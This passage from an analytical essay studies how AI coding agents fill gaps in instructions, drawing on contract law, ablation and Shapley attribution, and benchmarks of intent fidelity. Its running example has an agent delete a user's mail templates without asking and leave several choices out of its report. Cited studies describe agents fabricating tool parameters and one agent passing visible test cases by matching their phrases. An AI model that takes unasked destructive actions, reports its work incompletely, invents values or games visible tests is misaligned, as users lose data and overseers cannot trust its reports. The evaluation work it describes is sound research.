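There is a good case that the developer specified a published default, because the developer is one of the agent's principals and has put its wishes in writing. Mowshowitz points out that the Model Spec is the only source of root-level instructions, so OpenAI treats at least part of the document as instructions to the model.

The case is weaker for guidelines, because a rule that a hint in the context can override is hardly a command. The model may also never see the document while it works. Training on the document could have produced the behavior, but so could training on the vast amount of other text, and an outsider usually cannot tell which did.

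The answer also depends on whose instruction the analyst is examining. If a published default settles a point and the agent follows it, the developer specified that point. For the user, who may never have read the default, the agent still filled it in. The analyst can record both facts by labeling the point "specified by the developer, default for the user".

The developer has specified only what its text determines. A rule that models should do careful work might require reset links to expire, but OpenAI could not cite that rule to show that it had specified a 60-minute limit, because specific descriptions imply general ones but not the reverse.

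Published defaults also affect how an analyst should interpret a user's silence. Suppose the web shop's agent runs on a GPT model. The user said nothing about the mail templates, but OpenAI's default is for the model to control side effects and tell the user about them. Deleting the templates without telling the user therefore goes against OpenAI's instruction, even though it contradicts nothing the user wrote. Whether the agent had implied authority to delete them is a separate legal question.

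The distinction helps determine how to correct unwanted behavior. If the agent followed a published default that the user dislikes, the user can override it with an instruction. If the agent departed from a published default, the developer has a fault to fix. If the agent acted on an unpublished tendency, nobody promised that behavior and it may change with the next update, so a user who likes it would be wise to ask for it explicitly.

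### What contract law does with gaps

Contracts leave things out too, and courts have to decide what happens when the parties disagree about a point they never settled. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) examines the default rules courts use, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise.

The usual approach is to supply the term that most parties would have wanted, known as a majoritarian default. This saves most people the trouble of writing the term down. OpenAI (2025) describes its own defaults similarly in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, calling them helpful in many cases but acknowledging that they would not work for all users and contexts.

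An agent following this approach would fill a gap whenever most users in the same position would accept the result. That is too simple if the few who object would suffer badly, so the agent should also consider the cost of a mistake. Let *q* be the share of such users who would reject the default, *L* the cost to them if the agent uses it anyway, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

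*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose answering a question takes the shop's user two minutes. If one user in ten would reject the 60-minute expiry and need ten minutes to change it, guessing takes up one minute of a user's time on average, so the agent should go ahead. If one in ten still needs the old templates and would take five hours to rebuild them, guessing takes up 30 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. These numbers are invented, and the first result would change if a long expiry time let someone break into an account.

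The value of *q* depends on what users want, so it can be high even for a choice the agent makes in nearly every run.

Ayres and Gertner's more original point was that courts should sometimes choose a term the parties would *not* have wanted, in order to make a party reveal information. They called such a term a penalty default. Their best-known example is the English case Hadley v. Baxendale (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering the mill's broken shaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had not known that the delay would keep the mill closed. This rule gives a mill owner who wants lost profits covered a reason to explain the situation in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

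Under US law on the sale of goods, a court can supply a reasonable price if the contract leaves it out, but will generally not enforce a contract that omits the quantity. A court can find out what goods normally cost, but has no similar way to find out how many a particular buyer needed.

The same division would suit an agent ordering packing boxes for the shop. It can look up a reasonable price, but if the user gave no quantity and the shop's records do not suggest one, it should ask and order nothing until the user answers. A developer could also make an agent delete files only when the user expressly tells it to.

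A penalty default works only if the person it inconveniences has the missing information and knows about the rule. It suits a user who thought the point was obvious, because that user can easily supply the answer. But a user who has never thought about the matter, or cannot describe what they want, just gets an unfinished job.

Sometimes the agent knows something the user doesn't. The shop's user may not know that the old templates exist, while the agent has just read them. The agent should then be responsible for mentioning them, and a rule that punishes the user's silence would punish the wrong party.

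Eric Posner's *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) disputes the theory as a description of the law, arguing that the standard examples have other explanations. The idea can still be useful for designing agents, since developers can adopt a rule whether or not courts ever did. Agents also have an advantage over judges because they can ask before they act. A judge fills the gap after the deal has gone wrong, when the parties have reason to lie about what they wanted.

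### Norms that nobody writes down

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) applied the economics of contracts to AI. They argued that designers cannot write a complete reward function (the formula that scores an AI system's behavior during training) for much the same reasons that people cannot write complete contracts: nobody foresees every situation, and some of what matters is hard to describe or measure.

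Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who both carry boxes across a room. One day a vase is in the way. If the robot's reward depends only on the boxes, it has no reason to avoid the vase. The worker's contract does not mention vases either, but the worker walks around it because laws and shared norms fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems also need some way to draw on these norms.

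On this view, when its instructions don't cover a case, an agent should ask only if the norms don't cover it either, or if they conflict. Any competent programmer knows not to store passwords as readable text, so the web shop's agent doesn't need to ask. Programmers also have a norm against deleting a colleague's files without asking, which covers the templates. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Newsroom America reports that the October revision added defaults on following relevant social norms.

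But norms vary, and an agent may mistake its own habits for everyone's. No general norm would have led the agent to the 15-minute rule, which is specific to one company. The agent could have found the rule only by reading the company's policies or asking someone who knew it.

Asking a question is also more disruptive when an agent works alone for hours, because the work may stop until somebody replies. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to look for ways to pose a question and keep working in the meantime, or to make its choices easy to see and reverse. They say that waiting for a human is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. By that standard, the web shop's agent could have set the links to 60 minutes, mentioned this in its report and finished the page, but it should have stopped before deleting the templates.

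## Measuring how much an instruction determined

An agent has no reason to ask about a point the user has already settled, but it isn't always obvious which parts of a result the instruction settled. An analyst can find out by removing part of the instruction, running the task again and seeing what changes. This method, called ablation, can also help trace harmful behavior and score how faithfully an agent followed the user's intent.

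To decide whether an act factually caused a harm, courts similarly ask whether the harm would have happened without the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this but-for test as by far the dominant test for factual causes. An analyst can rerun the agent's task without the instruction instead of having to imagine what would have happened, as a court does. Because agents vary from run to run, the result is the rate at which the same outcome occurs without the instruction.

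### Removing one clause

Let *p*₁ be the share of runs in which an element appears with a clause present, and *p*₀ the share with that clause removed and everything else unchanged. The clause determined the element to the degree

*p*₁ − *p*₀

Here are some invented results for the password-reset page. This agent is less consistent than the one in the earlier classification, which nearly always added the new library.

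| Element | Runs with the full instruction | Runs with the clause removed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing mail service | 98 of 100 | 35 of 100 | Specified |
| Expiry after 60 minutes | 90 of 100 | No clause mentions it | Default |
| New library | 20 of 100 | No clause mentions it | Run variation |

The clause about the mail service raised the service's use by 63 percentage points. In the other 35 runs, the agent presumably found the service in the shop's code and used it without being told to.

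The mail service and the 60-minute expiry appear at similar rates under the full instruction, so only removing the clause distinguishes them. Removing the other clauses one at a time would also show whether any of them affects the expiry indirectly. If the expiry's rate stays near 90 whichever clause is removed, the expiry is probably a default.

No natural cutoff separates a default from run variation. An element that appears in 55 of 100 runs could be labeled either way, so it is better to report the rate along with the label.

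The margin of error on the 63-point difference is about 10 points either way with 100 runs on each side, and about 22 points with 20 runs on each side. Even the smaller experiment would show that the clause about the mail service matters, but it could easily miss a clause that changes a rate by 10 points.

### A ratio measured in bits

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use information theory to estimate how much of a text came from the person who prompted the model. If *x* is the human input and *y* the output, their measure is

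*I*(*x*;*y*) / *I*(*y*)

The denominator is the self-information of the output, −log₂ *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model would produce this output with no prompt. It measures how surprising the output is, in bits, and each bit halves the probability. The numerator is the mutual information, which is the amount of that surprise the human input removes:

*I*(*x*;*y*) = *I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*), where *I*(*y*|*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*)

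Suppose the model would produce a sentence with probability 1/64 without the prompt and 1/4 with it. The sentence carries 6 bits of surprise without the prompt and 2 bits with it. The prompt therefore removed 4 of the 6 bits, and the ratio is 0.67.

Xie and colleagues estimate *p*(*y*) without rerunning anything. They feed the finished text to the model without the prompt and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit). They then do the same with the prompt included. If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, they use an open model instead.

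Their baseline is an empty prompt, which suits measuring how much the person contributed overall. To measure what one clause contributed, an analyst would have to compare the full instruction with the same instruction without that clause.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, with 2,000 originals of each. They gave models either the full text to polish or only a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The ratio was lower when the person supplied less, in every combination of model and type of text they tested. It also fell when the model wrote a longer text from the same title, and when a higher temperature made the output more random. It changed little when they varied the writing style or added either of two instructions meant to inflate it, such as telling the model to choose words it rarely uses.

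In 2,500 real conversations with ChatGPT, requests to edit or rewrite generally scored higher than requests for help with writing. One editing request scored 92.86%, and one creative request scored 16.14%.

Human annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of cases and agreed with the measure's ranking in 95.93% of them. But Xie and colleagues included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and they told the annotators to judge contribution as the human's share of the total information. The agreement shows that people can apply this definition to fairly clear cases, but not that the definition matches what they would ordinarily call a contribution. The researchers also warn against equating this kind of contribution with creativity or originality.

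### When the agent would have done it anyway

Suppose the user asks for links that expire after 60 minutes. The agent would choose 60 minutes in 90% of runs without the request and chooses it in every run with the request. The request raised the probability by only 0.1, but the ratio is 1 because the request removed all the surprise, which was only about 0.15 bits. If the agent would have chosen 60 minutes in only 1% of runs without the request, the ratio would still be 1, but the request would have removed 6.6 bits.

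Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, separate two questions that help explain this result. The probability of necessity applies to cases where the request and the element both occurred, and is the chance that the element would have been missing without the request. The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where neither occurred, and is the chance that the request would have produced the element. Under two assumptions, they are

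necessity = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

sufficiency = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

| Case | Without the request | With it | Difference | Ratio | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing mail service | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 60 minutes, when requested | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| The sentence with 6 bits | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

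For the requested expiry, the ratio (1) matches sufficiency but is far from necessity (0.1). The ratio is enough for a user who wants to know whether the request will work, but a user who wants to know whether the agent chose 60 minutes because of the request needs the necessity value. For the sentence, the ratio matches neither probability, so the ratio and sufficiency are different measures.

One assumption is that nothing else differs systematically between runs with and without the request, which an analyst who controls the runs can arrange. The other is that the request never prevents an element that would otherwise have appeared. This is less certain because instructions sometimes backfire, but Tian and Pearl also give limits that hold without this assumption. For the mail service, the probability of necessity would still be between 0.64 and 0.66.

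### Two causes that are each enough

The requested 60 minutes is close to a case of overdetermination, in which an outcome has two or more causes, each sufficient on its own. In a clearer case, the tool's developer and the user both tell the agent to use the existing mail service. If the analyst removes either instruction alone, the agent still uses the service in 98 of 100 runs. If the analyst removes both, the agent uses it in only 35.

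Removing one instruction at a time gives a difference of zero for each, although together the two raised the rate by 63 points. The ratio has the same problem, since it is 0.98 for both instructions together but zero for either one if the other stays in place.

*ContextCite*, a tool that traces a model's statements to sentences in the material it received, probably has this weakness too. *ContextCite* (2024) suggests that when several sources contain the same information, the response might change only if all of them are missing. The tool also finds no source for a fact that came from the model's training rather than from the material.

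According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold two wrongdoers liable when each did enough to cause the whole harm. A single wrongdoer is almost always liable even if the other sufficient cause was natural, such as an avalanche. Similarly, an analyst can name both instructions as sources of the mail service, or record the requested expiry as both specified and a default.

The law treats pre-emption differently. If one sufficient cause takes effect first and stops another from operating, only the person behind the first is liable. The agent's log can sometimes show whether this happened. If the agent set the links to 60 minutes before the user's message asking for 60 arrived, the request did not cause the choice.

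An analyst can test for overdetermination by removing related clauses together. If the other cause is the model's own habit, the analyst can't remove it from the prompt but can change the request. If the user asks for 45 minutes and the agent uses 45 in nearly every run, the user's words can override the habit. This doesn't show which of the two produced the 60 minutes in the original run.

### The same question about training works

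In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) propose a counterfactual test in which an AI output infringes on an existing work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Under this test, an output can infringe on a work it doesn't resemble, and one that closely resembles a work can pass if the model had another way to produce it. Liang and Lu intend the test to complement existing copyright rules.

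Their mathematical model treats each work as a point in space. In one version, the AI can generate anything that lies between existing works. If there are four works on a line, at 0, 1, 9 and 10, the AI can generate any point from 0 to 10. Without the work at 0, it can reach only 1 to 10, and without the work at 10, only 0 to 9. Outputs between 1 and 9 therefore don't depend on any single work, and the test permits them.

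The AI can still generate an output at 5 if only one of the works at 9 and 10 is missing, but not if both are. Liang and Lu show that a group of creators can therefore have a claim that none of them has alone. If the test considers only one work at a time, however, an overdetermined output infringes nobody's rights. Courts usually reach the opposite result when a harm has two sufficient causes.

This matters more as training collections grow. The share of possible outputs that depend on any one work shrinks toward zero if new works seldom differ much from existing ones, but it may not if breakthroughs continue.

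Liang and Lu's test depends on whether an output is possible, not how often it occurs, so it would be too strict for instructions. The agent used the existing mail service in 35 of 100 runs without the clause. Under the test, that element would therefore not depend on the clause at all, even though the clause nearly tripled its frequency.

Removing a work from the training data is also much harder than removing a clause from an instruction. Liang and Lu accept that retraining a model without one work is usually infeasible. They suggest approximating the effect of removing it, or checking whether models not trained on the work produce similar outputs.

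### Sharing credit between clauses

Clauses can also depend on each other. Suppose the user writes "send the link through Pigeon", and the system prompt explains that Pigeon is the shop's nickname for its existing mail service. Neither clause is much use alone, so removing either one eliminates the full 63-point effect. Adding the two results makes the clauses seem to account for 126 points. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a simpler example in which two parts of a prompt each receive a credit of 1 for a total effect of 1.

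The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this double counting. The analyst imagines adding the clauses one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each clause raises the rate when it arrives. For clause *i* among *n* clauses, this is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is any set of the other clauses, |*S*| is the number of clauses in it, and *v*(*S*) is the share of runs in which the element appears when the instruction contains only the clauses in *S*. The credits add up to the total effect, clauses with identical effects get equal credit, and a clause that never changes that share gets none.

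| Two clauses | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Loss from removing one | Shapley credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is enough | 35 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 31.5 |
| Both are needed | 35 | 35 | 35 | 98 | 63 | 31.5 |

Two duplicate clauses get the same Shapley values as two clauses that need each other, but a developer can safely delete one clause only from the duplicate pair. Shapley values are useful for dividing credit, but an analyst also needs the rates behind them to tell these cases apart.

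Naudot and colleagues found that randomness can break the adding-up property. If the analyst measures a combination of clauses again each time it appears in the formula, the results differ by chance and no longer cancel out. Measuring each combination once and reusing the result restores the property, but can make the model look more predictable than it is.

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) measured interactions directly by giving two open models the problem "3+2=" with 8,192 combinations of instructions and worked examples. Wrong examples such as "2+2=3" made the correct answer less likely, but two of them together usually reduced its likelihood by less than the sum of their separate effects. Even so, a simple statistical model that gave each part of the prompt a fixed effect explained about three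 quarters of the variation, and its estimates closely matched the Shapley values. Adding up separate effects may often be good enough, though real instructions can interact much more than arithmetic examples do.

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied Shapley values to skills, which are step-by-step guides for agents. They tested three skills of 9 to 11 steps. When they removed one step at a time, many steps tied in importance. Shapley values separated the steps, and removing those with the highest values made performance fall fastest. Each version of a skill ran on only three test problems, so its score had to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which probably contributed to the ties. They measured success at the task, so an analyst studying the web shop would have to replace the success rate with how often each element appears.

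Testing one part at a time can work well in other settings. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared ways of choosing which prompt to improve in a team of agents. Changing one agent's prompt at a time gave results close to Shapley values based on the same kind of change, while using 79% fewer tokens. Both led to better choices than a method that removed whole agents.

### Edits that change more than intended

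If the analyst deletes the whole clause "send the reset link through the existing mail service", the agent has no instruction to send a link and might let customers reset their passwords by answering a security question. Some of the drop from 98 to 35 would then come from removing the instruction to send a link. Changing the clause to "send the reset link by email" keeps that instruction and removes only the choice of service.

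Running the faulty test more often won't remove its bias. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows this for teams of agents, where the bias arises because deleting one agent's message changes the input to every later agent that would have read it.

Even a carefully chosen edit changes the length of the prompt, and models can react to that or to the presence of any extra text. In the arithmetic experiment of Lauziere and colleagues, adding a single underscore to the prompt made GPT-OSS-20B slightly less likely to answer correctly. Telling the model to pretend to be a math expert hurt its performance about as much as telling it to ignore what came next.

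A placebo edit helps separate the effect of a clause's meaning from these side effects. The analyst replaces the clause with irrelevant text of about the same length. For the shop, this could be a sentence about where the opening hours appear. If the agent uses the mail service in 98 runs with the real clause, 37 with the placebo and 35 with neither, the clause's meaning matters. If the agent uses it in 90 runs with the placebo, most of the apparent effect comes from something other than the clause's meaning.

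*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes how a placebo test showed that the first interpretation of a result was wrong. The researchers gave a language model trained only on French a short French–English vocabulary list before each question in an English test. Scores on three tasks seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points. In a controlled comparison, relevant lists raised scores by 2.33 points and random lists, the placebo, raised them by 2.60, so the translations had not helped. The original comparison had also changed the language of the answer template, which inflated the gain.

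*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) used the same method on AI-written guides for data-science tasks. Models passed 67.5% of the tests with the real guide, 66.9% with a guide of nearly the same length (within 1%) about setting up office supplies, and 68.3% with no guide. These differences are small enough to be chance. Huang warns that a placebo made of irrelevant instructions can also change a model's behavior. For example, the sentence about opening hours might lead the agent to edit the contact page, so trying several different placebos is safer.

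When an edit changes several things at once, testing an extra version that changes only one of them can isolate its effect. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) studied whether small models could repair their own code. In one comparison, the failed code, an instruction about the failure and the length of the prompt all changed. The researchers tested a version that added only the instruction and found no detectable effect. They still could not separate the effect of the code from that of the longer prompt.

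### The cost of running a task again

Tracing a single response with *ContextCite* takes 32 times as much computation as generating it. Agents' tasks are longer, and *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that recent methods for tracing agents' actions need more computation as the record gets longer and as the number of actions examined grows.

The password-reset request has three clauses. Testing the full instruction and the three versions with one clause removed, 100 times each, takes 400 runs, or about 133 hours if each run lasts 20 minutes and they run one after another. Computing exact Shapley values requires testing all eight combinations of clauses, which takes about 267 hours. With ten clauses there are 1,024 combinations, and the same experiment would take nearly four years.

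Running many copies at once saves time but doesn't reduce the total cost. The exact calculation in *SkillShapley* required up to 2,048 versions of one skill, each run on three problems. *SkillShapley* also introduces a way to approximate the values from a few hundred versions.

The same runs can supply rates for all ten elements of the shop, so adding an element takes little extra work. If only the deleted mail templates matter, an analyst can restart the agent from a saved state just before the deletion. This takes much less compute than full runs, but it misses any effect the clause had on the agent's earlier steps.

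### Tokens and decisions

Xie and colleagues' measure avoids most of this work because it is computed from the tokens of a finished text. However, they designed it for ordinary prose and leave code to later research. In an agent's output, the number of tokens is a poor guide to the number of decisions. Hundreds of lines of routine page code may follow from one decision, while the command that deletes the templates takes only a few tokens, so a score for the whole output would mostly reflect the page code.

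The agent could also delete the templates with several different commands. Each command has its own token probability, and the analyst would have to add them all to get the probability of the decision. Counting runs is simpler, because the analyst only has to check whether the templates were deleted. But counting measures rare events poorly. If the agent deletes nothing in 100 runs, its true deletion rate could still be as high as 3%.

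One advantage of bits over a list of elements is that splitting a decision into several does not change the total, if the analyst calculates each part's probability given the parts already known. Once the analyst knows that the shop has a table called "password_resets", the fact that it has a separate table adds no bits.

Neither unit measures how much a decision matters. If the agent deletes the templates in half its runs, the decision to delete them carries one bit, while the exact wording of the page may carry hundreds. An analyst should therefore report the deletion separately instead of including it in a total.

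## Scoring fidelity to what the user meant

To judge whether a result is what the user meant, an evaluator needs a record of the user's wishes, including the ones left out of the instruction. Knowing which elements the instruction determined is not enough. In an experiment, researchers can create the record by writing a complete request, removing part of it and keeping the original as an answer key.

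Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, did this with 30 requests for travel plans, business analyses and technical documents. Each complete request covered eight dimensions of intent. One of them, for a guide to New York, went roughly like this:

| Dimension | In the request |
|---|---|
| What | A five-day travel guide |
| Why | To see the famous sights and some hidden ones in limited time |
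| Who | First-time and returning tourists |
| When | Spring or fall |
| Where | Mainly Manhattan |
| How to do it | Organize the guide into daily themes |
| How much | 15–20 attractions in 3,000–4,000 words |
| How it should feel | Exciting but reassuring |

Peng then made seven versions of each request, each missing one dimension. The "what" stayed in every version because it names the task. Six models answered the Chinese versions, and three of them also answered English and Japanese translations. Including answers to the complete requests, the models produced 2,880 outputs.

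### Filling a slot and filling it correctly

The language model DeepSeek-V3 gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 for how well it served the user's goal, then two marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each dimension. The structural mark records whether the output includes anything for that dimension. The fidelity mark records whether what it includes matches what the complete request specified.

Suppose a user wants a competitor analysis for business clients, but the request no longer mentions them. A model that writes for consumers has filled the "who" slot with the wrong audience, so it earns the structural mark but not the fidelity mark. Similarly, if the company has a 15-minute rule for reset links, a web shop whose links expire after 60 minutes has an expiry time, but not the one the user meant.

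An output's total fidelity is the weighted sum

fidelity = Σ *w*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the fidelity mark for dimension *i* and *w*ᵢ is the importance of that dimension for the kind of task. Peng counted a total below 0.8 as a deficit. Among the Chinese outputs, 25.7% had a deficit despite a perfect overall score. Among the 634 English outputs with complete scores, the share was 58.6%. The overall score did little to tell outputs apart, since 84.7% of the Chinese ones received a 5. One business analysis got a 5 without using the methods of analysis named in the complete request.

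Two people also scored 60 of the outputs. The model judge had given 25 of these a perfect overall score of 5.0 even though they had a deficit, while the people gave them a mean overall score of 3.12. That is close to the mean of 3.00 they gave to ten outputs that the judge had also marked down.

By Peng's measure, models recovered the missing information in 31.5% of 2,520 removals. They did so far more often for travel (51.4%) than for business (22.7%) or technical documents (20.5%). They recovered the method most often (55.0%) and the audience least often (15.6%).

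A model can recover a dimension without having worked out what the user wanted. Two models that saw only the title and subject area labeled the location predictable in 10% of the travel tasks, yet the outputs recovered it in 85% of cases. Peng attributes this to partial credit, which any plausible default could earn.

### How far to trust Peng's figures

The answer key still included the content Peng had removed from the request, so a low mark for a missing dimension shows that the model lacked information, not that it disobeyed. An agent that was never given the 15-minute rule breaks no instruction by choosing 60 minutes. The judge also gave the overall score without being told what Peng had removed, so some of its 5s may have been fair scores for the request the model received.

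The total also covers the dimensions still in the prompt, where a low mark can mean the model ignored an instruction. This may account for much of the deficit. Fidelity fell by 0.061 on average when models failed to compensate for a removed dimension and rose by 0.118 when they succeeded. Failures were about twice as common, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The breakdown by language is also hard to reconcile with the 31.5%. Peng reports the highest recovery rate for English, followed by Japanese and then Chinese, but the three English figures average only about 24%.

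The human check is small, and both raters were research collaborators. Their overall scores agreed barely more than expected by chance. They were also stricter than the judge, giving an average of 3.90 to 15 outputs that it had scored highly on both measures. This strictness may account for more than half of the gap on the 25 outputs. The raters' fidelity scores were more consistent than their overall scores and correlated much better with the judge's (0.695 versus 0.251). This is the study's best evidence for scoring dimensions separately.

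DeepSeek-V3 was the main judge and also one of the six models tested. Peng discloses having co-founded a company that develops tools for writing structured prompts. The eight dimensions come from a prompting format that Peng introduced in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). In that earlier study, prompts written in the format scored higher on average than short ones (4.61 against 4.34 out of 5), but lower on travel planning.

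The percentages need independent replication with newer models, but the distinction between filling a slot and filling it correctly is useful whatever the results.

### Tracing each item to a source

Outside experiments, evaluators rarely have a complete request to use as an answer key, but they can still check whether each item in the result has a source.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) applies this check to voice agents that handle calls about flights, personnel matters and computer problems. A parameter is a value an agent passes to a tool, such as a booking code. A model judge flags a parameter as fabricated if it cannot trace the value to a user statement, an earlier tool result, a policy, simple arithmetic or a standard convention in the field.

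Fabrication is one of five kinds of failure that the judge rates from 3 (no problem) to 1 (serious). An invented value that only affects a lookup gets a 2, while one that changes the database gets a 1. The conversation's faithfulness rating is the lowest of these five ratings. Across 12 systems, 43.5% of conversations received a 1.

Some systems ranked differently on faithfulness than on task completion. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had a completion rate of 0.74 but a faithfulness score of 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system built on GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks (0.61) but was much more faithful (0.75). These scores are weak evidence about invented parameters in particular, because the most common failure was breaking company policy, which occurred in 61% of conversations. The judge agreed with human linguists at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other, but the linguists could read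 the candidate judges' analyses, including those of the judge that was chosen, which probably raised the agreement.

Requiring a source for everything an agent writes would be too strict. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes derivable parameters from generative ones. An email's recipient is derivable and should come from the user or something the agent has read, while the message is generative, so the agent may compose it. The wording of the password-reset page is also generative.

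The 60-minute expiry is harder to classify. It has no source, but the agent had to choose some number. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, separates reasonable defaults from invented values and lists assuming a critical value without explanation as one way to mishandle a gap. A missing source shows that the agent filled something in, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the choice was reasonable.

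Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, label sources for a different purpose, which is to evaluate models that play the user when researchers test agents. A model judge lists the key pieces of information in a conversation, such as requirements, decisions and technical values, and attributes each to the user or the agent. A score then compares the share supplied by real users with the share supplied by simulated ones. If real users supply 60% of the information and simulated users supply 75%, the simulation is probably making the agent's work too easy. When Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to help with debugging, the score was worse in about 94% of comparisons. Because the score compares totals over many conversations, it does not show that each label is correct.

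One of their examples shows how an agent's choice can turn into a user's requirement. A user building a voice assistant asked for accurate speech models that could run on an ordinary processor. The agent suggested two, faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M. Another model then summarized what the user wanted and listed both by name among the constraints. An evaluator who used that summary as an answer key would penalize a second agent for picking different models that worked just as well. The web shop's answer key should likewise come from what the user said or wrote, because a key based on the finished page would make 60 minutes a requirement.

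### Fidelity beyond the demonstration

A result can also look right when the user tries it once and fail later. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested this by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. They define the fidelity of the delivered agent *a* to a requirement *q* as

*F*(*a*; *q*) = *V*(*a*) × E[*μ*(*x*, *y*)]

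Here *x* is a case the agent might meet in use, *y* is the outcome when the agent handles that case, and *μ* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the outcome satisfies the requirement. E is the average over cases and repeated runs. *V* is 1 if the delivery meets basic conditions, such as starting up and changing only permitted files, and 0 otherwise.

The same formula could apply to the password-reset page. If the page scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 for four equally common kinds of customer, its fidelity is 0.625. If leaving the checkout alone is a basic condition and the agent edited the checkout, the fidelity is 0, however well the page works.

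Nobody can test every possible case, so Wang and colleagues estimate fidelity from hidden ones. In 20 of their 25 tasks, the coding agent saw two example cases and the evaluators kept six others back. The written requirement covered everything the hidden cases tested. Five models, all working in the same scaffold, attempted every task:

| Task | Best average result |
|---|---|
| Build a new agent | 19.1 out of 100 |
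| Add features to an existing product | 31.6 out of 100 |
| Improve a working agent | Closed 4.7% of the remaining gap to a perfect score |

Eleven of the attempts to build a new agent ended with at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one, the model Qwen3.6 built a database agent that recognized phrases from the two visible cases and failed all six hidden cases.

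The averages are rough because the main comparison used one attempt per model and task. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on one task three times, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Most of the work was also graded by a model from the same family as at least one of the models it graded. But the gap between visible and hidden cases is too large for these problems to explain easily.

This kind of fidelity covers only the stated requirement. An agent could score 100 and still make additions its user dislikes, as long as those additions don't break a stated condition.

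### Three scores for the password-reset page

An evaluator can keep these different questions apart by giving three scores. The combination is new, and nobody has tested it.

1. **Specified elements honored** is the share of what the instruction states or implies that the result delivers.
2. **Filled-in elements acceptable** is the share of the agent's own choices that the principal accepts.
3. **Filled-in elements disclosed** is the share of those choices that the agent's report accurately mentions.

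Dictated elements count toward none of the three, because nobody chose them.

By the earlier classification, the password-reset job has three specified elements, one dictated element and six filled-in ones, counting the separate token table. The agent honored all three specified elements.

The other two scores need some assumptions. Suppose the company has a 15-minute rule and order confirmations still use the old mail templates. The user accepts the new library but dislikes the new login page. The agent reports that it added a password-reset page using a new library and that links expire after 60 minutes. It mentions no other choices.

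| Filled-in element | Acceptable | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate token table | Yes | No |
| Expiry after 60 minutes | No | Yes |
| Cheerful tone | Yes | No |
| New library | Yes | Yes |
| New login design | No | No |
| Deleted mail templates | No | No |

The agent therefore honored all 3 specified elements. It made 6 choices of its own, of which 3 were acceptable and 2 were disclosed. The user can correct the expiry time as soon as they read the report, but the report includes no warning about the templates.

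Suppose a second agent does the same job but sends the links through a new mail service, against the instruction. It also makes six choices of its own and reports all of them. Two are minor settings the user wants to change.

| Score | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specified elements honored | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Filled-in elements acceptable | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Filled-in elements disclosed | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
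| One score: elements honored or acceptable | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

Both agents get the same single score, but their users have different problems. The first user has to restore deleted files that the report never mentioned. The second has an agent that ignores an instruction but is open about its own choices. In a practical example of what combined scores can hide, Zhou and colleagues report that some scores from earlier studies rated simulated users more highly when the researchers had told those users to accept broken work.

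Even with three separate scores, deleting the templates counts as no worse than an unwanted page design. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using *EVA-Bench*'s scale and reporting the lowest rating alongside the shares. The deletion would get a 1, while the second agent's worst choice would get a 2. The lowest rating also depends less on how finely the evaluator divides the work. If the evaluator splits the token table into three acceptable elements, the first agent's share of acceptable choices rises from 3 of 6 to 5 of 8, but its lowest rating is still 1.

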